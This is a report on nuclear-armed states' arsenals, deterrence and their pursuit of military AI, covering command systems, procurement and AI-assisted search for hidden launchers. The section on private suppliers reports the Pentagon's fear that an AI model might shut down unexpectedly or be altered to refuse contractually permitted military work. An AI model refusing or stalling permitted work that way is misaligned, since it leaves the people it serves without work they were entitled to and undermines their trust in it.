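# What nuclear-armed states want from artificial intelligence, and how it could change their strategic calculations

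## What do nuclear-armed states need, and what can AI do for them?

Nuclear-armed states are the nine countries that possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. All nine are modernising their arsenals, and all nine are investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks for which people would otherwise need perception or judgement. Some of this software works inside nuclear forces. Much of the rest goes into reconnaissance, conventional weapons and headquarters. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argue that even AI with no nuclear role can affect the risk of nuclear war, because conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, satellites and command links. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace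 Research Institute.)

### The nine arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were usable, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The warhead and launcher figures in the table below come from this chapter, and the last column draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances* (2025).

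| State | Usable warheads | Main launchers | Using nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 long-range missiles, in silos and on mobile launchers; 13 missile submarines; about 60 bombers; many shorter-range systems | Keeps the option, including against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 missiles in silos; 14 missile submarines; 65 bombers | Keeps the option; rejected a no-first-use pledge in 2022 |
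| China | 620 | Missiles in silos and on mobile launchers; 6 missile submarines; about 20 bombers | Pledges no first use |
| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines; about 50 aircraft | Keeps the option and is deliberately vague about when |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4 missile submarines | Keeps the option |
| India | 190 | Land-based missiles; 48 aircraft; 3 missile submarines | Pledges no first use |
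| Pakistan | 170 | Land-based missiles; 36 aircraft; a sea-launched missile in testing | Deliberately imprecise |
| Israel | 90 | Land-based missiles; aircraft; probably submarines | Does not acknowledge having the weapons |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles of short to intercontinental range | Made a conditional pledge in 2016, but often threatens nuclear use |

Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, while Britain has only about 40 at sea at any given time, all on one submarine. American and Russian crews can launch their alert missiles within minutes of an order, whereas Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda assume that Israel does the same. China and India long did so too, but they may now have begun to put a few warheads on their missiles (about 34 for China and 12 for India, though both figures are very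 uncertain).

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) deploy dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An opponent cannot tell which kind of warhead an incoming missile carries, and destroying one of these missiles in a conventional war may mean destroying part of a nuclear force.

China repeated its no-first-use pledge in a November 2025 white paper, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints in part. (NWSs are the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, recognises.) Such a pledge reassures other governments only if they believe it. Some Indian strategists have questioned whether India's pledge would hold, and outside analysts now debate China's pledge because China has been filling silos with quick-launch missiles.

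### Deterrence and stability

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. The threat has to shape another government's expectations before anyone fires. In its July 2025 strategic review, the French government called deterrence "a contest of wills" that aims to sow doubt in the adversary's mind.

The threat loses its force if the attacker can destroy the weapons behind it. States therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks threaten that ability because they target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the system that commands them, rather than its cities. These attacks may use nuclear or conventional weapons.

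A calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of an arsenal matters. Suppose a state has 20 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one launcher survives, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If the state has 400 launchers and nothing else changes, about 20 survive on average, and the chance of losing them all falls to roughly one in 800 million. Assuming independence overstates the defender's chances, since a new method of tracking submarines, for example, might expose every boat at once. France keeps both submarines and aircraft partly for this reason. Its review describes the pair as protection against unexpected breakthroughs in air defence, missile defence or submarine detection.

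Strategic stability means that no side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up its arsenal quickly (arms-race stability). Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, weaken crisis stability. As Kristensen and Korda explain, one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so a government that expects an attack may feel pressure to fire its silo missiles before it loses them. Russia and the United States have defended their high alert levels on these grounds for decades.

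The same worry drives arms races over a longer period. Kristensen and Korda suggest that perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states modernise their arsenals is to keep a secure second strike as rivals' offences and defences improve. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron similarly justified adding warheads to the French arsenal by saying that France had to keep its power of "assured destruction" in a more dangerous world.

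The same weapon can be both stabilising and destabilising. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a government that has them does not need to fire early. But a missile launched from a submarine near an opponent's coast arrives much sooner than one launched from another continent, leaving the opponent less time to think.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a government considers a nuclear order, gives it and carries it out. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes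 the system's basic requirement as "always/never": an authorised order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These two demands are in tension, because automation that helps an order get through a damaged network can also remove a check that would have stopped a false order.

The chain starts with sensing. Satellites detect the infrared signature of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Software has long applied fixed rules to the sensor data to identify a launch and the missile's trajectory, and human operators check the result.

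Officers then have to judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The American system looks for confirmation from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not produce a convincing alarm by itself. AI helps at this stage too. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. The data had previously stayed in separate systems.

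If the warning looks real, the president confers with advisers and commanders and decides how to respond. In the United States, Russia and France, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while in China a collective body may have to approve it. Software can display information and support planning at this stage, but people make the decision, and just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in charge of it.

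After a decision to launch, commanders transmit the order as an emergency action message. It can travel by landline, undersea cable, aircraft and hardened satellite, because some of these links may not survive an attack. Machine learning can help keep the equipment running by predicting failures. In the last step, execution, crews at missile silos, in submarines and aboard bombers receive the order and carry it out.

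The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, from 1957, could reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. The president can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands, only if the sensing, assessing, conferring and transmitting all fit within that time.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how far newer AI has entered the nuclear chain. Kristensen and Korda write that analysts assume it is used mainly for support functions, such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Mishra and Reiner describe a wider set of uses, including analyzing satellite images of missile launchers and reading diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension. The accounts differ partly because of how they define the nuclear chain, since intelligence analysis supports it but also serves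 other purposes. The evidence is also uneven, as Mishra and Reiner name a working system for combining warning data but none for reading diplomatic messages.

### Kinds of AI

The word "AI" covers techniques that fail in quite different ways.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, and the same input always gives the same output. Missile warning software is the standard military example. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems because they can inspect the logic and predict the result. However, these systems are poor at handling events that their rules don't cover.

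In machine learning for recognition, engineers train a model on many labeled images or signals, and the model learns which patterns go with which labels. Deep learning, the most capable version, passes data through many layers of simple computing units. It has greatly improved the recognition of objects in pictures and of acoustic and electromagnetic signatures. An intelligence service can use it to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Deep learning depends on good examples, which are scarcer in military work than in commerce, and it may fail on inputs unlike those it trained on. Even its designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

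A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, code or analysis on request. A military staff might use one to summarise thousands of intelligence reports. The model can state falsehoods fluently, and Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that the phrasing and layout of its answers may themselves influence readers.

An AI agent takes in information about its surroundings, makes decisions and acts towards a goal with little or no human help. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work. Mishra and Reiner give the example of OFFSET, a drone-swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which some agents plan the mission, others choose routes and others interpret sensor data. Engineers can build agents from any of the other techniques, so an agent may have the same faults. It may also act on a mistake before a person notices.

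### How a capability changes a government's calculations

A new AI tool can affect a government's nuclear reasoning by changing what the government can do to others, what it fears others can do to it, how long it has to decide, and how much it trusts its information.

Better surveillance and guidance can make a counterforce attack look feasible, which Chernavskikh and Palayer think may embolden the state that has them. But even after finding its targets, the attacker needs enough weapons to destroy silos, airbases and submarines that are hardened or far apart, all within a short time. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore expect the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. They see more danger for smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Conventional attacks on nuclear-related bases already happen.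 In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

A state that fears the same capability in an opponent's hands may build more weapons, disperse them or plan to fire them sooner. China is the most likely current example. Chernavskikh and Palayer judge that it is building up its forces probably partly because it worries about whether its deterrent would survive advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. A state that responds by making its forces harder to find has less reason to fire early in a crisis, although its rival may respond to the larger or better-hidden force by building more weapons itself.

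AI could give leaders more or less time to decide. Software that detects a launch sooner or combines sensor reports faster gives them extra minutes. The US Department of Defense has assessed that China's warning satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. But if AI also speeds up the conventional fighting around a crisis, leaders may feel they have to keep pace with it. The danger is greatest for states that keep missiles ready to launch on warning, and for neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles have a short distance to fly. Where warheads are kept in storage, the delay before any launch leaves some time to discover a mistake.

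Governments can trust their information too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it gets worse when the output is hard to interpret and time is short. The usual counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who did not pass on what turned out to be a false alarm. A government that distrusts its sensors may mistake a breakdown or a cyberattack for the start of a nuclear strike. Independent sources that agree, or a system that clearly shows how it reached its result, could reassure leaders that no attack is under way.

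None of these routes requires the capability to be real. Suppose the attacker's true chance of destroying each launcher in the 20-launcher state is only 50 per cent. About ten would survive, and the chance of losing them all is about one in a million. If the state's leaders wrongly believe that the figure is 95 per cent, they expect one survivor and a 36 per cent chance of losing everything. They will plan on that basis and may order more launchers or put missiles on alert, and the other side then has to respond to real launchers and real alerts. The attacker can also be wrong, and may overrate a new targeting system and take risks that the system cannot support.

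Governments do misjudge each other's forces. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's non-strategic nuclear warheads, which are meant for shorter-range use. The increase had still not happened by June 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Checking such estimates has become harder since New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Britain and France have also stopped publishing the size of their stockpiles. AI adds to the guesswork because satellite photographs, which can reveal a silo, cannot show how reliably an opponent's software tells a missile launcher from a lorry. The opponent may also have reasons to hide or exaggerate that reliability.

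Mistaken beliefs can also keep the peace. An attacker who overestimates how well the other side has hidden its submarines may hold back from a strike that would have worked.

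## Which AI capabilities have the nine states asked for and bought?

The nine governments disclose very different amounts about the military AI they want, so a comparison has to weigh the evidence as well as count programmes. A government's own strategy or budget shows what it has asked for, but not whether the product works. A foreign government's assessment may draw on secret intelligence, but the officials who write it may have reasons to stress the threat. Journal articles and procurement notices show that someone is studying or buying a tool, but they rarely show that a military unit uses it. Press and industry reports give the most detail, though many repeat a manufacturer's claims.

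Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), is the most systematic attempt to sort through such material for three of the nine states. She first read what the governments had published on nuclear policy and military AI. Those documents contain little about hardware, so she used technical, media and industry reports to pick out the weapons with the strongest potential for AI. Her list therefore includes weapons that AI could improve as well as weapons that already contain it. China's DF-26 missile, for example, is on the list because it is supposed to hit moving ships, and pattern recognition would help it do so. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the American Trident submarine missile, and she notes that the guidance system of the Minuteman III, the American silo missile, does not learn or adapt.

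### United States

In the strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. (The Trump administration uses this name for the Department of Defense.) The memo sets up seven projects, each under a single leader and each due to give a first demonstration within six months:

- Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
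- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry builds faster simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians.
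- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

The public text does not contain the word "nuclear", although a classified annex covers further initiatives. Project Grant comes closest to the subject. It is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo gives no further detail. Hegseth may have in mind software that tracks how an opponent reacts to American military moves and suggests the next one. The opponent might struggle to tell such pressure from preparations for war.

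Hegseth put speed above caution throughout the memo. He wants the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not written into law, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Nuclear planners prefer predictable, rule-based software, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-day timetable.

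The officers who run the nuclear forces have asked for less. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that he would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same testimony, which Saalman quotes, he said he needed data scientists and that there was still a gap to bridge before AI could enter "the nuclear systems architecture". This suggests that he had not yet built newer AI into that architecture.

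A more recent outside assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026), agrees that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. According to the paper, the department concentrates on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work, and has used it for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Work on nuclear uses continues more quietly, for example in the cyber defence of NC3. Saalman lists more American nuclear systems, but many of the entries come from an Air Force centre's list of areas where AI might be useful.

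In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of them conventional drones and vehicles.

### China

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will shape how armies sense, decide and fight. They see this as following "informatized" war, in which the side with better networks and data has the advantage. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress on China's military lists investments in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns.

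Saalman draws on a 2021 study of Chinese military contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2020, Chinese military units and state aerospace institutes ordered software for analysing satellite images, parts for drone swarms and a platform for detecting cyberattacks. The army hired 4Paradigm, a company that sells an automated machine-learning platform for decisions and modelling. Another unit bought a system that processes text in several languages, which would be useful for reading foreign documents. These contracts are good evidence of demand, but they are now six years old and predate the spread of large language models.

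Most of the evidence on the newer models comes from the press. The *South China Morning Post* reported in January 2024 that military researchers had connected an experimental AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The same newspaper reported in March 2025 that the armed forces were using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for non-combat support. Saalman also cites an American analyst's 2023 study of Chinese writing on ChatGPT, which found interest in seven applications, including logistics, training, decision-making and cyber warfare.

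Evidence about AI in China's nuclear forces is weaker. Saalman thinks China's nuclear-capable bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion" in their decision aids and sensors, but she found no discussion of AI in connection with its submarine-launched missiles. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response as capabilities its nuclear force needs. AI could help with each, but the government has not said publicly which ones it uses AI for.

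Chinese scholars do explain why they would want it. In a 2018 report, two researchers at Tsinghua University argued that American reconnaissance could weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation without destroying any missiles. They suggested deceiving or attacking an enemy's sensors in response. They also thought that better reconnaissance might calm governments that distrust each other by giving leaders more credible information. The same report makes both arguments, which suggests that Chinese interest in AI is neither purely offensive nor purely defensive.

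### India

India's Ministry of Defence names many uses for AI but avoids discussing nuclear ones. In 2018 a ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as a field for AI, without details. In July 2022 the Department of Defence Production published a long catalogue of military AI that covers robots, surveillance, cybersecurity, logistics, human behaviour analysis and equipment maintenance. Saalman observes that the catalogue never uses the word "nuclear". Indian officials mostly present AI as a way to guard borders against infiltrators, smugglers and terrorists. The officials at the United Nations whom she approached refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, and older online reports of Indian conferences that touched on the subject have disappeared.

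India's announced budget for this work is small. In 2019 the ministry created a Defence AI Project Agency and gave it one billion rupees a year, roughly $12 million. This figure excludes other AI spending by the armed services and state laboratories.

The clearest Indian link between AI and nuclear weapons is in missile production. In February 2025 the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory said that it was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the Agni and Prithvi families, which can carry nuclear warheads. Saalman adds the Akash to this group, but it is an air-defence missile that most inventories of India's nuclear forces omit. India's Rafale fighters, which she counts as nuclear-capable, carry equipment from the French company Thales that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models, according to industry reports. Her evidence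 is weaker for India's older Mirage fighters, which she infers have some AI because France has upgraded its own.

India has not said publicly whether the software it uses to detect infiltrators at the border is also used to track Pakistan's mobile missile launchers. Pakistani planners may assume that it is.

### Russia, Britain and France

The most useful Russian primary source is a concept paper on weapons that use AI, which the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022 and later submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It sets out aims and principles, including human responsibility for the use of force, but lists no programmes and gives no budget. The ministry also opened an AI department in 2022. Since then, the war in Ukraine has produced plenty of evidence about Russian drones but very little about AI in Russia's nuclear command system, apart from older automated systems. Public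 knowledge of newer AI in the world's largest nuclear arsenal therefore comes from scattered official remarks and foreign guesswork.

Britain is more open about its conventional plans than its nuclear ones. In its June 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government endorsed a "digital targeting web", a network that connects sensors to whichever weapon is best placed to strike. Ministers promised to spend more than £1 billion on it and deliver it in 2027. A 2022 policy paper commits Britain to political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording allows for AI in supporting roles but doesn't confirm that Britain uses any.

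In 2019 a task force in France's armed forces ministry recommended that the country use AI for intelligence, planning, cyber defence, robotics, logistics and maintenance. In 2024 the ministry created a central agency for defence AI, known by its French initials AMIAD, with a budget of about €300 million a year and a classified supercomputer. More recently the ministry signed an agreement with Mistral, a French developer of language models. The agreement is open to the French atomic energy commission, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, but the ministry has not said whether the warhead designers use the models.

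### Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

Israel uses military AI heavily, but its government does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons, so no official document could describe AI in a nuclear role. At the start of 2025 the Ministry of Defence set up an administration for AI and autonomy. Most of what outsiders know about the software already in service comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli soldiers about its use in Gaza.

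Pakistan's air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and the government approved a national AI policy in 2025 that is mainly about the civilian economy. Neither reveals anything about the nuclear force. Pakistani writers follow Indian purchases closely, and one source Saalman cites for the Rafale's image processor is a 2023 article on how Pakistan should respond.

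Outsiders can hardly check the claims North Korea publishes. In March 2025 its state media reported that Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and called for giving such technology top priority. Scientific papers offer somewhat firmer evidence. A 2024 study for *38 North*, an American website about the country, found that North Korean researchers were working on machine learning for wargames and for the safety of nuclear reactors.

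The table shows the strongest kind of public evidence that each state is pursuing each type of capability, whether for conventional or nuclear forces. "Official" includes claims by state media, and "little known" means that public sources are inconclusive.

| State | Intelligence and surveillance | Planning and decision aids | Uncrewed systems | Maintenance, production or training | General language models |
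|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Official | Official | Official | Official | Official |
| China | Contracts, foreign assessment | Contracts, foreign assessment | Contracts, foreign assessment | Industry | Press |
| India | Official | Little known | Official | Official | Little known |
| Russia | Press | Little known | Official | Little known | Little known |
| Britain | Official | Official | Official | Official | Press |
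| France | Official | Official | Official | Official | Official |
| Israel | Official | Press | Official | Little known | Press |
| Pakistan | Little known | Little known | Press | Little known | Little known |
| North Korea | Little known | Little known | Official | Journals | Little known |

The table shows some evidence of uncrewed systems for every state, and these systems are easy to display at parades and trade fairs. Decision aids leave less evidence, so a blank for Russia or Pakistan is only weak evidence that their staffs don't use them.

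### Maintenance, training and internal security

Much of the AI closest to nuclear weapons does routine work such as predictive maintenance. Sensors record things like vibration and temperature, and a model learns which patterns came before earlier breakdowns, so mechanics can replace a part before it fails. Among the American examples Saalman describes, the Air Force has flown small drones around its B-52 bombers to record the condition of their surfaces, and the office that manages the F-35 fighter has bought predictive software from C3 AI. India's navy is thought to be adding AI to the system that monitors propulsion, electrical power and damage aboard its next warships, including nuclear vessels.

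Better maintenance can make more of a state's nuclear force usable without adding weapons. If a state owns 20 mobile launchers and 70 per cent of them work on a given day, it has 14 usable launchers. Raising the share to 85 per cent gives it 17, which makes a disarming strike harder. However, an opponent will see more launchers leaving their garages and may not know whether the cause is software or a decision to raise the alert level.

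The United States also wants AI to help maintain its warheads. It has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so it depends on inspection and computer simulation to judge whether its ageing warheads would still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, proposed in its 2024 AI strategy to use machine learning to compare inspection data with simulations and to speed up design and manufacturing. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would have access to its models. Its plans there included work on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war. The government has since placed AI for research at these laboratories under a larger programme, the Genesis Mission.

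India's missile engineers could use software that finds flaws early to build safer missiles, but they could also use it to build more missiles faster. A rival would have trouble telling which they were doing until the missiles appeared.

Training is another common use. The Chinese company DataExa sells the armed forces a wargame called AlphaWar, and researchers at the military's Information Engineering University reportedly run simulations in which a machine commander learns from each battle. The Pentagon's Ender's Foundry has a similar purpose. Simulated opponents cost little to run and are always available, so officers can practise a crisis many times. But these opponents behave as their programmers imagined, and if they always back down when threatened, officers may expect a real enemy to do the same.

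Governments also use AI to monitor their own people. In nuclear forces, software can search access records, messages and travel for unusual behaviour that might reveal spies, saboteurs or staff who have become unreliable. India has developed facial and voice recognition and tools that evaluate patterns of threat. The Indian company Grene Robotics sells an AI system for defending sites such as nuclear installations against drones. There is almost no public evidence of how the nine states use such tools on the people inside their nuclear forces, which is unsurprising, since disclosing the methods would help those people avoid detection.

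Such searches usually flag far more innocent people than guilty ones, because so few people are passing on secrets. Suppose that a nuclear force employs 20,000 people, four of whom are passing on secrets, and that the software catches three of the four while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 203 people, of whom 200 are innocent. Investigators can work through a list that long. But a leader who treated everyone on it as a traitor would lose many experienced officers and frighten the rest, perhaps including those whose job is to report that a warning looks false.

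### Dependence on private companies

For most of the nuclear age, governments built their own military software or hired contractors to build it. The most capable language models now come from companies that sell mainly to civilians, and the United States has gone furthest in buying these models. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, eight companies have agreed to provide AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, in its first five months. The department says that using a range of suppliers will keep it from being locked in to any one.

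When the first seven of these deals became public in May 2026, DW noted that Anthropic was missing. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had worked with the military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, listed the uses: intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

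The dispute between Anthropic and the department began over contract terms. Hegseth's January strategy required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic accepted all lawful uses except fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the later court opinion to reconstruct what happened next. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to drop the exceptions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

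Both sides based their arguments partly on reliability. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and said that to its knowledge the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Amodei added that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should take part in them.

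The department feared that the company's restrictions could make the software fail. The appeals court wrote that Hegseth raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining important operations. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports from the ruling that the department also feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

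Courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic as a risk, which he made under different laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. By mid-October the company had asked all the judges of that court to reconsider, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

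The case matters for nuclear planning because it shows how a military can lose a tool that its staff already rely on, although Anthropic's two exceptions do not name nuclear weapons and Hegseth's strategy does not propose giving a language model any part in launching them. In March, Amodei wrote that the country was in the middle of major combat operations, and he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had replaced it. A nuclear command that used a commercial model to summarise warning reports would face the same problem and be less able to tolerate a gap. Having several suppliers would reduce the disruption, but each replacement model has its own faults, which staff would have to learn.

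When a state buys from a foreign company, that company's government also becomes involved. India's Rafales depend on French image-processing equipment. In September 2025 the American company Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. France seems to have chosen Mistral partly to protect itself against this kind of decision. Chinese forces can buy from domestic companies, which are less able to refuse the state.

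States with little money or few allies can also use open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone with suitable computers to download, modify and run without permission. Pakistan, Russia and North Korea could all do this, and no supplier could switch the model off afterwards. They would still need chips, engineers and good military data. A downloaded model may be able to summarise a report in Korean or Urdu immediately, but it will not recognise a rival's missile launchers until someone has collected and labelled pictures of them.

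## Can AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

A state can protect its nuclear weapons from a first strike by putting them in reinforced silos, by owning so many that some survive, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that accurate weapons and better sensors are undermining both reinforcement and hiding. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a reinforced silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

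Hiding therefore matters more. A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries a missile out of its garrison in a crisis and can fire it from a place the attacker did not know in advance. A missile submarine does much the same under water, for weeks at a time. But satellites can photograph launchers parked in a garrison, and *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) assumes that they can also see any submarine in port or on the surface. Weapons that have already left are harder for an attacker to find.

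### What AI adds to the search

Intelligence services already collect far more data than their analysts can look at. An image-recognition model can go through satellite photographs of a province and pass on only the frames that contain something shaped like a launcher. Other software can combine a radar image taken through cloud with an intercepted radio call from the same valley. A model may also learn the routines around a missile vehicle. The vehicle needs fuel, guards and roads that can bear its weight, so the traffic around it could suggest where it is even if no camera has photographed it. A sensor that covers a wide area in little detail can direct another, such as a drone's camera, to take a closer look.

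*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) expects that a military with AI tools could find and follow an opponent's nuclear forces more quickly. It is not publicly known how well these tools work against a nuclear-armed rival's dispersed launchers.

False alarms are the main difficulty in sorting the data. If a region has 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of similar size, a model that recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lorries will produce 95 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. If a second sensor with the same error rates checks every report, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the false reports fall to about 10 and the correct ones to about 90. Combining sensors makes the list much more useful, but it also misses about five more launchers, and a disarming strike has to destroy nearly every launcher.

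### From a sighting to a strike

To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher, track it as it moves, and hit it before the information goes out of date. AI helps most obviously with detection and identification. Tracking also requires a sensor in the right place at every moment.

A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can cover a little over 8 kilometres in ten minutes. If the attacker loses sight of it for that long, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle covers about 7,850 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so halving a gap in coverage cuts the area to a quarter. In practice, rivers, steep ground and a lack of roads keep the launcher out of much of the circle, and software with terrain data can exclude those areas from the search.

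The launcher can also move while the attacker's missile is in flight. An intercontinental missile can take up to half an hour to arrive, so even if the attacker knows the launcher's exact position when firing, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 1,960 square kilometres by the time the missile lands. To hit it, the attacker would have to fire from closer, redirect the weapon in flight or catch the launcher while it is standing still.

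Real coverage has such gaps. A research proposal that the Stanton Foundation (2021) published as an example for grant applicants reports an early finding that night and cloud leave "crucial gaps" in the tracking of mobile missiles. Radar satellites work in both conditions and are the most likely way to close these gaps. But Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms-control scholar, doubted in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) that a radar constellation then proposed in the United States could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently. He still considered the launchers' survival "not guaranteed" because the American arsenal was so large. His study predates modern image recognition and the large satellite constellations of recent years, so his doubts about tracking may be out of date.

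An attacker also has to act on the data. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies North Korea's missiles at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, asked in Inside Science whether the United States could integrate everything its satellites collect "with very high reliability" and deliver it in time. Errors build up across the four steps. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys about 81 per cent of the launchers. Destroying 99 per cent requires each step to work about 99.75 per cent of the time.

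### How many launchers would survive?

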